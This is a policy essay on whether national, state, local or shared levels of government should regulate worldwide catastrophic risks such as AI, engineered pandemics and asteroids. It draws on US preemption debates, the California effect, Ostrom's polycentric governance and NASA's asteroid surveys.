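A national government may also create a worldwide risk, and it has a poor incentive to limit that risk. Suppose a research program is worth 2 billion dollars a year to the United States, but the chance of a virus escaping leads to 1,000 expected deaths a year, spread evenly around the world. At 10 million dollars a life, the expected loss is 10 billion dollars a year. Only about 41 of the expected deaths are American, a loss of 0.41 billion dollars. A cost-benefit analysis that counts only Americans would approve the program, although its expected harm to the world is five times its benefit to Americans.

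Those who argue from national self-interest reply that the risk to a country's own citizens is already large enough to justify much more protection. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. If such a catastrophe killed five billion of nine billion people, each person would have a 5/9 chance of dying in it. The risk to each American is therefore about 1% over ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Even if Ord's figures were ten times too high, a typical American would be about as likely to die in a global catastrophe as in a car accident.

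Lerner gives a similar answer about climate change. He thinks appeals to the fate of humanity will persuade few Americans to cut emissions, and that they would respond better to news that cleaner air improves health where they live.

These replies hold when protecting foreigners also protects the country's own citizens. They are good reasons for the United States to spend more on disease surveillance, for example. They don't hold for the research program above, where the benefit to Americans exceeds the risk to Americans, and they are much weaker for a country the size of Belgium.

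### Why a nation might overrule its own states

The conflict between national and state regulation is currently sharpest in an American dispute over AI. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) argued that a national law should preempt, or override, state rules on how companies develop AI models. States would have stayed free to set many rules on how people use the models, for instance in hiring. The paper responded to SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, which the governor later vetoed. None of its three main arguments is specific to AI.

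One argument concerns state capacity, a government's ability to carry out the tasks it takes on. Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that California, with a 60-billion-dollar deficit and state pay scales, could hire the experts it would need. They added that state legislators cannot see classified intelligence, which matters for weighing a safety rule against national security. The general principle, that a government shouldn't regulate a danger it cannot understand, would apply equally to dangerous pathogens or nuclear materials. It would also rule out most countries, since few have California's budget or concentration of experts, so the argument favors large, well-informed governments rather than nations as such.

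Another argument for national regulation is that companies sell AI models across the whole United States, as they do phones and electrical goods, and a single standard spares them from meeting a different one in every state. This argument is strong when state rules contradict each other, but weaker when they differ only in strictness, because a company can often meet the strictest rules and sell everywhere. Companies also sell phones and AI models worldwide, so the same argument gives some support to common rules among nations.

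If companies follow the strictest state, that state in effect sets the national rule. Ball and Rozenshtein consider this the most fundamental problem. A safety rule trades a lower risk of disaster against slower progress, and most Americans affected by a California rule cannot vote there. In general, the people who bear the costs and benefits of a risk decision should have a say in it. This principle also counts against federal regulation, because an American decision about a worldwide risk affects billions of people who cannot vote in American elections. It applies to inaction too, since a state that permits a dangerous activity exposes its neighbors to the risk without giving them a say.

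Lerner's points about experiment and redundancy also support leaving power with states, and Ball and Rozenshtein's points about shared stakes also support moving it to a world body, so neither set of arguments favors national governments in particular. The best reason to regulate at the national level is practical. A nation is usually the largest unit that can enforce its own laws and, in a democracy, the largest whose voters can remove the people in charge.

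### When Congress has overruled the states

American history gives some evidence about how this works. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, reviewed how Congress treated state authority over new technologies during the past century. They found three main purposes behind preemption, which closely match Ball and Rozenshtein's arguments:

- **Uniformity.** Congress wanted to keep conflicting state laws from fragmenting a national industry. In 1958 it created a federal aviation agency after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft flying under different rules.
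- **Outliers.** It wanted to stop one state from imposing its preferences on the rest of the country.
- **Expertise.** It wanted to use knowledge that the federal government was best placed to build, especially on national security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

Vermont was the clearest outlier. In 2014 the state passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect in 2016, President Obama signed an act that replaced such state rules with a much weaker federal standard. No other state had a labeling requirement in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would start once enough other states joined, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Fu and Phillips-Robins infer that preemption is justified only if an unusual state's rule is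 also badly designed and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard. In Vermont's case, a broad consensus of experts held that the labeled foods posed no additional risk, so overriding the state did little to reduce safety. Overriding a state rule against a real catastrophic danger would reduce it more.

Congress has also rarely preempted state law without a federal replacement. When it overrode state rules on food labels around 1990, it wrote tough national rules and let the states enforce them. The Supreme Court has gone further, holding that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. That is hard to reconcile with one of Ball and Rozenshtein's proposals, which would forbid states to make technical standards for AI mandatory until the federal government had done so, leaving no government able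 to impose them in the meantime.

Fu and Phillips-Robins argued in 2025 that the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of AI models, but that a general override of state AI laws was unnecessary. They also warned supporters of preemption that a single national regulator can become a bottleneck. Critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration have slowed innovation well beyond what safety requires, which echoes Lerner's complaint about centralization.

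### If the national government does nothing

The most serious objection to relying on a national government is that it may not act. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, answered in its 2024 paper *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* that federal work was already under way. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute under an executive order by President Biden, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The institute survived under a new name. It evaluates models and writes guidelines but cannot compel companies to follow them.

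Ball and Rozenshtein gave a better answer, that doing nothing can be a decision. The Senate discussed catastrophic risk at length in 2023. A year later, its bipartisan working group recommended spending $32 billion on AI research and gave rules on models a low priority. Neither major presidential candidate campaigned for such rules. If Congress has weighed a danger and chosen to accept it, a state that regulates anyway is overriding a national choice.

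Given that record, inaction on AI in 2024 may well have been deliberate. It is harder to believe that inaction on other risks was. Wiener's account of neglect predicts that a legislature that has never considered a danger will also fail to act on it. Shulman and Thornley found that the United States was spending too little to protect against pandemics even by its own cost-benefit standards, which a government that had considered the matter carefully would have little reason to do. A deliberate choice should leave some trace, such as a hearing, a vote or a published estimate of the risk.

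Ball and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to preempt state laws early, because companies plan investments years ahead and a bad state rule could permanently put the industry on the wrong path. But Fu and Phillips-Robins found that the best moment usually comes after state laws have begun to conflict and before they are entrenched. By then the industry fears many state rules more than one federal rule, and will accept a compromise. In their examples, Congress tended to strengthen federal oversight after serious accidents, as with aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, or to set national rules once states had begun to write their own, as with food labels and car emissions. A country cannot wait for an accident that would be a worldwide catastrophe, and banning state laws early would remove the other prompt for Congress to act.

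## The case for states and cities acting first

States and cities gain less from preventing a worldwide catastrophe than larger governments do, yet in the United States they have often acted before Washington. The clearest case is climate change, where Farber (2025), in *Climate Policy Havens*, noted that state and local governments acted first, although a global problem seems an unlikely one for them to take on. Engel and Orbach (2008), in *Micro-Motives and State and Local Climate Change Initiatives*, asked why citizens would pay the whole cost of a local measure whose benefits they share with the entire planet. By then most states and hundreds of cities had adopted such measures. The same puzzle arises for other worldwide risks. In the earlier example, California lost about half a billion dollars a year by paying alone for a measure whose value to the world was a hundred times its cost.

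### Why a state might act anyway

That calculation counts only Californian lives, as if voters cared nothing for people elsewhere. The measure saves 48 Californians and 9,952 other people a year, and it costs California $520 million more than the Californian lives are worth at $10 million each. It would break even if Californians valued each outsider's life at about $52,000, roughly half of one percent of the value they put on their own.

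However, voters can only show such concern for a danger they have noticed, and party politics helped keep their attention on climate change. Farber found that states often acted in conscious opposition to Republican presidents. After President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, the governors of New York and California formed an alliance to keep to its targets. The alliance eventually included 23 governors. An obscure danger that neither party has taken up would not get that kind of support.

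Outsiders may also pay much of a rule's cost, which can turn California's loss into a gain. Californians accounted for about one in eight American consumer dollars in 2020, so they might pay only an eighth of the cost of a rule on firms that sell nationwide. Even then, the state would gain only if the rule's worldwide benefits were at least 26 times its total cost, so for a worldwide risk, shifting costs to outsiders mostly corrects a bias toward doing too little. Excessive rules are a greater danger when the benefits stay within the state. If a rule cleaned only California's air and Californians paid an eighth of the cost, they could gain even if the rule cost almost eight times what it was worth.

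A state may also contain few of the potential victims but many of the firms that create the risk. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) attributes California's prominence in the AI safety debate partly to its position at the center of AI development. A rule there can reduce the worldwide risk far more than the same rule in Ohio. California would still receive less than half a percent of the benefit, but the total benefit would be much larger. But the state also depends on those firms for jobs and taxes, which gives it a reason not to regulate them.

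Local side benefits can be large enough to justify a rule without any worldwide benefit. State policies that tend to cut greenhouse gases date back to the 1970s (Karapin 2024), before global warming reached the political agenda, so the states that first adopted them must have had other reasons. California supported electric cars partly because it wanted to compete in the world car market, according to ICCT (2017), a research group on clean transport. Measures against tail risks vary in how much they help locally. Testing wastewater for new viruses also tracks ordinary influenza, which helps the state every winter. A rule against engineering deadlier viruses may bring the state no visible benefit, because people don't see the disaster it prevents.

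Finally, a state may act to change national policy. Fu and Phillips-Robins suggested that state legislators facing gridlock in Washington may pass a law to force federal intervention, to show that a rule is workable, or to strengthen their position when Congress negotiates a national one. Oregon banned ozone-destroying aerosol sprays before the federal government did. States can also sue, and Farber credits lawsuits that states supported with making the federal government regulate carbon emissions at all. If a state succeeds, it pays the full cost of acting only until the rest of the country joins, so state action is much cheaper than it looks.

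States may also push for national rules out of self-interest. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, argued that older, heavily developed states were already moving to regulate air pollution and gained a competitive advantage by imposing minimum standards on less developed states. If so, a state's push for national rules is weak evidence that the rules are good for the country. The motive matters less for a real worldwide risk, because the protection benefits the rest of the world either way.

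### The California effect

A state's strict rule can change behavior elsewhere even if no other government copies it. When a state with a large market sets such a rule, firms that want to sell there may find it cheaper to make one product that meets it than to make two, so they sell the stricter version everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995).

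Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year. A cleaner engine adds $200 to the cost of each car, keeping a second version in production costs $250 million a year, and the firm earns $3,000 on each car. For simplicity, assume prices stay the same. The table shows what each response to a strict state rule would cost the firm per year.

| Response | State has one-eighth of sales | State has 1% of sales |
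|---|---|---|
| Sell the cleaner car everywhere | $200 million | $200 million |
| Make two versions | $275 million | $252 million |
| Stop selling in the state | $375 million | $30 million |

The large state's rule spreads to the whole country, while the small state loses the carmaker. A state's rule therefore spreads only if its market is large and making separate versions is expensive. If a second version cost only $100 million a year, the firm would make one just for the large state, and the rule would stop at the state's border. The state also needs enough regulatory capacity to write a standard that firms can meet, test whether they meet it and punish those that don't.

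The remaining condition is that firms cannot escape a rule by moving. California's car rules apply to every car sold in the state, wherever it was made, so moving a factory does not avoid them. But a rule on how laboratories handle viruses applies only to work done in the state, so a laboratory can escape it by moving to Nevada. This limits the California effect for many worldwide risks, because the danger often comes from an activity rather than a product that customers buy. For advanced AI, a rule on models offered to Californians would still apply to a company that moved, but a rule on how companies train models might not.

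The effect can also work through other governments. In *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (Ma and Woods, 2022), Vogel explains that German carmakers in the 1970s had to meet California's standards to keep their American sales, so they pressed for European rules as close to California's as possible. A firm that has already paid to make its cars cleaner has a reason to want its competitors held to the same rule.

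The law professor Anu Bradford named the European version the "Brussels effect". In Kohler's summary, the European Union sets global standards partly because other governments copy its rules and partly because companies accept them beyond its borders. Kohler's example is the Union's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018. Privacy laws in Asia and the Americas later included elements of it. The Union is a group of nations and California is part of one, so the effect depends more on market size than on the level of government. The Union also has an important advantage over California because no higher government can cancel its rules.

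Evidence for the California effect is good for cars and poor for regulation in general. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, studied the adoption of car standards in 129 countries over twenty years and found a race to the top among poor countries as well as rich ones. Saikawa attributes it to countries' efforts to stay competitive as exporters. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied the cost of pollution controls in each American state between 1977 and 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". The two results are consistent, since a factory in Texas has no commercial reason to match a Californian rule on factory smoke.

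### How California came to regulate cars

Car emissions limits are the main example of a state acting first, and the California effect explains only part of what happened. In the early 1960s, California responded to smog in Los Angeles by setting the country's first limits on car emissions. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the car industry opposed the limits, and once they were law it argued that California was a special case that neither Washington nor other states needed to follow. A few years later, New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits, and the industry began asking for a national standard instead.

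In 1965 Congress gave the executive branch power to write emission rules for cars. In 1967, after a long fight over preemption, Congress made federal rules override state ones. Only California could ask for a waiver, or federal permission to keep stricter standards, because it already had its own rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the car industry had come to accept two standards but not more.

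Carmakers could therefore divide their production when they had to. If making two versions had been too expensive, every American would already have been driving a car built to California's standard, and a national law would have changed little. The industry asked for federal rules because it faced the prospect of a third and fourth standard, so California could not have changed national policy without New York and Pennsylvania.

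Carlson (2008), in *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*, counted at least nine rounds in which California set ambitious emission standards and the federal government typically followed within a year or two. Between the mid-1960s and 1990, the standards cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by more than 90%. Other states may choose the California standard or the federal one but cannot write their own. Carlson thinks adopting California's standards nationwide from the start might have cost much more than letting one state try them first.

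Carlson also argues, contrary to the usual account, that California became a capable regulator largely because federal law singled it out, and that its later climate rules would not have existed without that federal help. If so, California is better evidence for states leading with national permission than for states acting alone.

The federal government can also refuse states permission to act. In 2002 California passed a law to limit carbon dioxide from cars, and at least fifteen states said they would adopt the standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) denied the waiver California needed in December 2007, which stopped all of them at once.

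The waivers are again in dispute. In 2025 Congress cancelled California's authority to end sales of new gasoline cars by 2035, after Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied for relief. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal a federal regulation by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. California sued, and the case is pending. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, covering cars, trucks and garden equipment, one of them from 2009. California sued again, arguing that a waiver is not a regulation. On September 2 a federal judge in Washington issued a preliminary injunction ordering the agency to restore the earlier position (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*).

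The administration appealed on September 15, and on November 4 senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the four waivers (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). The waivers remain in place for now, but a successful repeal would bar California indefinitely from regulating tailpipe emissions, and a later president could not easily restore that power.

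### Many regulators as many experiments

Another argument for state action applies to states of any size. In a 1932 dissent quoted by Glicksman (2006), Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis praised the federal system for letting one state serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Americans have called the states "laboratories of democracy" ever since. The idea appeals across party lines, and the conservative Heritage Foundation's *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* uses it to defend state AI laws.

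Kohler describes how states have become the first to regulate technologies where Congress is slow. After California passed a consumer privacy law in 2018, about nineteen states adopted comprehensive privacy laws. Utah's AI law lets companies test products under temporary agreements that relax some rules. Connecticut state senator James Maroney convened more than 100 legislators from over two dozen states to work on AI rules. Connecticut's bill on discrimination by AI systems failed in 2024, but Colorado used it as the template for a law it passed that year. Kohler calls the trend "neither wholly good nor bad".

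Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of DuckDuckGo, went further in 2026. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, he argued that the variety of state AI laws, which critics complain about, is an advantage because AI is too big and fast-moving for one regulator and independent bodies produce independent ideas. Having many regulators helps most with the neglect that Wiener described. By the same arithmetic as Lerner's ten teams, if each of fifty legislatures independently had a 2% chance of taking up an overlooked danger in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 64%. The true figure would be lower, since legislators follow the same news and borrow each other's bills.

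But Weinberg would have Congress set minimum rules on existential safety, national security and harms that cross borders, with states free to go further. This is because Brandeis wrote of states experimenting "without risk to the rest of the country", and a lax state rule on a worldwide danger does create that risk. Such a rule also has the same weakness as an experiment that Lerner's rival nations faced. State experiments can still show whether firms comply and which definitions cause confusion.

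Lawfare, a law and policy publication, raised two further doubts about treating state laws as experiments. Laws tend to stay in force, so a rule without an expiry date is not much of an experiment. Some state AI laws will also change the products that people in other states use, so their effects won't be confined to the state that passed them. The California effect makes this second problem unavoidable, because the stronger the effect, the fewer unaffected states remain for comparison.

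### Races to the bottom, departing firms and symbolic laws

The fear of a race to the bottom is more justified for some worldwide risks than for ordinary pollution, where Oates and Revesz rejected it. Revesz argued that competition between states should produce roughly the right amount of regulation. This works when a state suffers the pollution it permits, because its residents then weigh the jobs against the dirty air.

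A worldwide tail risk breaks this link. Almost all the expected harm from a risky laboratory falls outside the state that hosts it, so California, or any other state competing for the laboratory, could gain by welcoming it. The objection is therefore strongest for activities that can move and whose harm falls almost entirely elsewhere. It is weak for products, because a state cannot attract carmakers by letting them sell dirtier cars, and Saikawa found standards rising.

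Besides competition, states face pressure from industry. Legal Planet's *Should the Feds Leave Regulation to the States?* warns that a state's largest industry may capture its government, and Kennedy, Okolo and Grillaert (2025), in *Risks of State-Led AI Governance in a Federal Policy Vacuum*, fear that states will be less able than a national government to resist AI companies. Kohler's account of Connecticut supports these concerns, since industry opposition persuaded the governor to threaten a veto, which killed the bill. But Congress has also yielded to lobbying, as it did to carmakers in 2025.

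Firms may also leave, which is how leakage happens within a country. Weinberg answers that compliance costs are trivial for the richest AI companies, but offers no measurements. Carlson reports that a group of northeastern states capped pollution from large sources and saw very little leakage between 1999 and 2002. This is an easy case, because a power plant that serves nearby customers is hard to move. Economists have also measured leakage from California's greenhouse-gas rules. The objection is strongest when a rule covers work that a firm can do equally well elsewhere. Firms that depend on the market are more likely to fight the rule, as Toyota and General Motors did.

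Some state laws may change nothing except public opinion. In *State and Local Regulation of Climate Change* (The Regulatory Review, 2018), Cary Coglianese and Shana Starobin accepted that state and local measures are presumably better than nothing, but worried that they could lull the public into thinking the United States was dealing adequately with climate change. This worry applies most clearly to pledges without enforcement, and to cities, which rarely control the activities that create a worldwide danger. If a city has no laboratories, its council's resolution against dangerous virus research matters only if it persuades a larger government to act. The worry applies less to a binding rule in the state where the laboratories are, even if its sponsors also wanted the publicity.

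## The case for dividing the work among levels

Each level of government has a serious weakness as a regulator of global risks, and some scholars conclude that it is a mistake to look for one right level. Regulation involves many jobs, from measuring a danger to punishing people who ignore the rules, and no single government does all of them well.

### Ostrom's polycentric approach

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the best-known case for dividing the work among levels in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), a paper for the World Bank. Cole recalled in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* (2015) that global climate talks had stalled, and that other scholars soon followed her in looking for policies that could work on a smaller scale.

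A polycentric system has many centers of decision-making. Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues introduced the idea in 1961 to describe metropolitan areas, where many governments of different sizes worked side by side in an arrangement most experts considered chaotic. The centers are formally independent, but they compete, sign contracts with each other and can take their disputes to a central body.

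Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, explained why dividing authority among several levels might work better than a single authority. Governments can use local knowledge, try different policies and copy what works elsewhere. They also watch one another, which builds trust that others are keeping their promises. People who lack that trust look for ways around a rule. Many measures also have local benefits, as when insulation cuts a family's heating bill. Large governments are still needed to deal with members that contribute nothing, restrain local tyrants and pay for science.

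Ostrom's evidence came mostly from local services and shared resources. In the 1970s and 1980s, reformers proposed merging more than 40,000 American police departments into about 400. Her group compared departments serving similar neighborhoods and found that small and medium-sized ones tended to respond faster, often at lower cost. In a study of 80 metropolitan areas, the most consolidated areas needed a third more officers to put the same number on patrol. However, few departments ran their own crime laboratory or trained their own recruits, and small ones obtained these services from larger agencies. The police studies are therefore better evidence for a division of labor than for small government.

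A study of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries found that regular monitoring by the users themselves affected the forest's condition more than the group's social ties or formal organization did. Ostrom also collected examples of failures by large authorities. In the late 1980s, fishers in Newfoundland warned that the cod stock was close to collapse, but the Canadian government trusted its own model, and the stock collapsed in 1992. Under the Kyoto Protocol, companies could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas formed in refrigerant manufacturing. Buyers paid more than 4.7 billion euros for reductions that should have cost about 100 million, and some firms appear to have produced the gas mainly to destroy it.

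### How far the local evidence extends

These studies refute the prediction that people never cooperate without an outside enforcer, but they are much weaker evidence about whether nearly 200 governments will cooperate against a danger they cannot see. Ostrom wrote that cooperation is likely when people agree that they have to change, receive frequent and reliable information, know who else has promised to act and that somebody is checking, and can talk to each other. Forest users can count stumps, but nobody can observe a fall in the yearly chance of a pandemic from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100, and governments hide their weapons programs. Forest users also suffer when they ruin their own forest, whereas most victims of an escaped virus would live outside the country that let it escape.

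Ostrom acknowledged that the global commons is far larger than those she had studied, and wrote that polycentric systems "are not a panacea". She discussed their problems, including leakage, inconsistent policies, unqualified inspectors, cheating and free riding, and still wanted a climate treaty. But she argued that doing nothing until governments agree on one maximizes the risk. Later writers have claimed more for polycentric systems. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* lists at least six advantages over climate policy directed centrally by national governments.

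The climate case also depends on the fact that any cut in emissions reduces the total. Laboratory safety is similar. As long as each laboratory's chance of starting a pandemic is small, the overall risk is close to the sum of those chances, so making some laboratories safer makes the world safer. Containing a virus that is already spreading depends on the country that contains it least well, so separate efforts by many governments are more promising for preventing an outbreak than for stopping one.

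### Esty on how and where to regulate

Daniel Esty, a Yale law professor and former official of the US Environmental Protection Agency, argued in *Toward Optimal Environmental Governance* (1999) that "how we regulate is more important than where we regulate". He traced bad environmental policy to three causes: poor information and administration, a mismatch between the regulator's territory and the area harmed, and pressure from organized interests. He thought such mismatches explained only a small part of the bad policy within the United States.

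One of his examples was Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic waste sites. Federal officials can study a chemical's toxicity once and share the results with everyone, but local officials know more about how people will use a particular site, so each needs the other's knowledge. Levels of government can also check one another. If state regulators ignore a polluting factory because its owners gave money to the governor's campaign, local or federal officials can demand action.

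Esty's own argument shows that global catastrophic risks are largely an exception to his slogan. He considered harm that crosses borders a more serious failure than overcentralized rules, and he held that worldwide problems "must be addressed at the global scale". He expected governments to cooperate least when a harm is hard to see and spreads widely across space or time, which is true of most of these risks. Better information would improve a nation's rules on virus research, but it would not give that nation a reason to take foreign deaths into account.

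### Van Zeben's bundle of tasks

The legal scholar Josephine van Zeben, in *Regulatory Competence Allocation*, divided regulation into three tasks that can each be assigned to a different level of government: setting the standard, turning it into detailed rules, and enforcing those rules through monitoring and penalties. She objected that the usual choice between central and local control treats regulation as one task.

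She weighs cross-border harm, differences in local conditions and savings from scale. When harm crosses borders, she puts that first, which favors a central standard. Once the standard covers the outsiders, local conditions can count for more in the other two tasks. Her method is more precise than the matching principle, which concerns the size of the regulator's territory but doesn't specify what the regulator should do there.

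Van Zeben also identified poor enforcement as the main weakness of such a division, since it can undo a good central standard. Local enforcers have a reason to neglect inspections because they pay for them while the benefits go largely to other places. She cited Sigman's study of American water pollution, which found that states still free rode under federal standards because they had discretion over how to carry them out. Sigman put the cost at only 17 million dollars and thought that the advantages of local control might outweigh it. Those advantages would be unlikely to outweigh the harm that could follow from skipped inspections at a laboratory that works on pandemic viruses.

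### Floors, ceilings, shared enforcement and treaties

Lawmakers can divide the work in several ways. A national **floor** is a minimum that states may exceed. A national **ceiling** is a limit that they may not exceed, and it usually comes with a floor, which makes the national rule the only one. Charlie Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025), an essay for the Institute for Law and AI, gives the example of nuclear power. Courts have held that federal law displaces state laws that regulate the construction and operation of nuclear plants or that are motivated by fear of radiation.

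Under **state enforcement**, the nation writes the rule and the states inspect and punish, as with American food labels. A treaty divides the work similarly. National governments agree on a standard, and each must then carry it out through its own laws and agencies.

Suppose a country has 40 laboratories that make viruses more contagious, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic. One outside inspection a year halves that chance, and four a year cut it to a quarter. The table shows the combined yearly chance for all 40.

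| Arrangement | What happens | Yearly chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| No rule at any level | No inspections | 0.40% |
| National floor of one inspection | A state with 10 of the laboratories requires four | 0.175% |
| National ceiling and floor of one inspection | Every laboratory has one | 0.20% |
| State enforcement of one inspection | States neglect half the laboratories | 0.30% |

The floor limits the damage from leakage. If five laboratories left the strict state, the total would rise only to about 0.19%, because they would still face one inspection a year elsewhere. The ceiling spares laboratories from conflicting rules and does little harm if one inspection is enough. If one is not enough, the ceiling stops states from requiring more, and nobody finds out whether four would work better. A ceiling without a floor, which forbids state rules while the nation has none, leaves the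 chance at 0.40%. State enforcement uses inspectors who know the laboratories, but it needs a national government that pays for the inspections, audits them and takes over when a state falls behind.

None of the arrangements in the table affects laboratories abroad. Suppose the world has 200 such laboratories and the yearly chance without any rules is about 2%. If the country inspected all its own laboratories, the world's risk would fall only to 1.8%, and if it closed them all, to 1.6%. A treaty requiring one inspection of every laboratory would lower the risk to 1%, or to 1.25% if the countries that joined had only 150 of the 200. Even a partial treaty would therefore reduce the risk much more than the best national rule, provided its members carried out the inspections.

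### Settling the line step by step

Bullock argues that lawmakers should not try to settle the boundary between federal and state power all at once. He was responding to a bill that the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025, which would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

His evidence is the history of earlier technologies. American cities were the first to regulate electricity, when power stations had to be within a few miles of their customers. States began to take over in 1907. After courts struck down state rules on sales across state lines, Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales in 1935 and left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have divided authority this way in the 1880s, before alternating current let power travel long distances.

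Bullock therefore wants Congress to override state AI laws only in narrow areas that it understands, and only as far as new federal rules extend. For instance, a federal law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies would displace only state whistleblower laws. Congress could also decide that nobody should regulate some activity, as it did for airline prices and routes in 1978, but it should make that choice deliberately. He suggests that any override last about two years, so that Congress has to revisit the question.

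He admits that some bad state laws would take effect in the meantime and accepts, like Ball and Rozenshtein, that early rules can lock an industry into a bad path. The line for electricity took about fifty years to settle, and mistakes along the way were survivable. With worldwide tail risks, regulators cannot safely use trial and error to learn which rules are too weak, a problem that state experiments share. The method also needs a higher authority that can eventually draw the line, and nations have none above them.

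### Blurred responsibility and gaps between rules

When several governments share a job, each can blame the others if nobody does it. Van Zeben cites the legal scholar William Buzbee, who argued that potential regulators invest less in a problem when many of them could deal with it. The result may be gaps rather than too much regulation. This free riding among regulators weakens Esty's hope that governments will check one another.

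The effect of overlap also depends on how the approvals combine. Suppose two regulators each wrongly approve 10% of dangerous experiments, and their mistakes are independent. Only 1% of the dangerous experiments go ahead if a laboratory needs both approvals, compared with 19% if either is enough. But requiring both would also block 19% of safe experiments if each regulator wrongly rejects 10% of them, again independently.

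Gaps in regulation are more dangerous for catastrophic risks than for emissions. A national rule might cover laboratories with government funding, a state rule might cover universities, and a treaty might cover weapons programs. A private company in another state would fall under none of them. If companies with something to hide look for such gaps, the one unregulated laboratory may be the worst. In the example above, suppose that 39 laboratories are inspected yearly and the last, a reckless one, has a 1-in-200 chance of starting a pandemic. It would pose more than twice the risk of all the others combined. Ostrom's argument that many small efforts add up is true in such a case, but it is misleading because most of the danger comes from the laboratory that nobody regulates.

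The most serious objection is that people can praise shared responsibility without saying who must act when nobody does. The European Union's principle of subsidiarity is a partial answer. Where the Union shares power with its member states, it may act only if they cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and it could do better. But van Zeben notes that scholars and courts have said little about what evidence would meet this test. The principle also does not oblige the Union to act when its members fail.

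Supporters of dividing the work would need to assign duties as well as powers. For the laboratory rule, they could give the national government two years to set minimum standards and let state rules stand in the meantime. They could make the states responsible for inspections and specify how many missed inspections would let federal inspectors take over, and who would pay. They would also need to make someone responsible for searching for laboratories that no rule covers.

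No international body can take over from a national government that fails. The 1961 definition of a polycentric system assumed a central body that could settle disputes, and the world has only weak versions of one. Supporters of dividing the work would therefore have to say which governments should go ahead without the others, how many must join before a treaty binds its members, and who pays for inspections in countries that cannot afford them.

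## Will one country pay to protect everyone? The evidence from asteroid detection

Asteroid defense is the clearest test of whether national self-interest can protect the whole world, because it is a single best effort, in which one country's success protects everyone. The commentary in Resources considered a case where impact was certain. But nobody knows of a large asteroid that is going to hit, so a country that searches is paying for protection against a very small chance of an enormous loss. The United States has paid for most of the search and has repeatedly finished late.

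### NASA's targets and deadlines

In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet crash into Jupiter and leave dark scars as large as the Earth. Four years later, under pressure from Congress, NASA set a goal of finding, within ten years, 90% of near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's) at least 1 kilometer across. It reached 90% in about 2011, some three years late.

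By then Congress had set a harder target. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005 required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by the end of 2020. An asteroid that size could destroy a large city but would not threaten civilization. When the deadline passed, astronomers had found roughly 40% of these objects. By 2026 they knew of more than 11,000, which is a little under half if the true total is about 25,000, or a little over half if it is closer to 20,000, as some recent estimates suggest.

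No other country has done anything comparable. NASA-funded surveys have made well over 90% of all discoveries, some of them with telescopes in Chile and South Africa.

Much of the delay was due to a lack of funding. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, noted that the administration had not asked for new money for the 140-meter search and Congress had not provided any. The table shows NASA's approximate spending on planetary defense, meaning the detection and deflection of asteroids and comets.

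| Fiscal year | Approximate budget |
|---|---|
| 2009 | $4 million |
| 2012 | $20 million |
| 2014 | $40 million |
| 2016 | $50 million |
| 2019 | $150 million |

In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 meters across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. Two months later the White House asked Congress to double the budget. Much of the later growth paid for DART, a deflection test, and NEO Surveyor, a new space telescope that has pushed the total above $200 million in some years.

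NASA needs the NEO Surveyor telescope because existing telescopes detect the sunlight that asteroids reflect, so a large, dark asteroid can look like a small, bright one or go unnoticed. NEO Surveyor will detect asteroids' heat instead. It will also operate in space, where it can search parts of the sky that the Sun's glare hides from ground-based telescopes.

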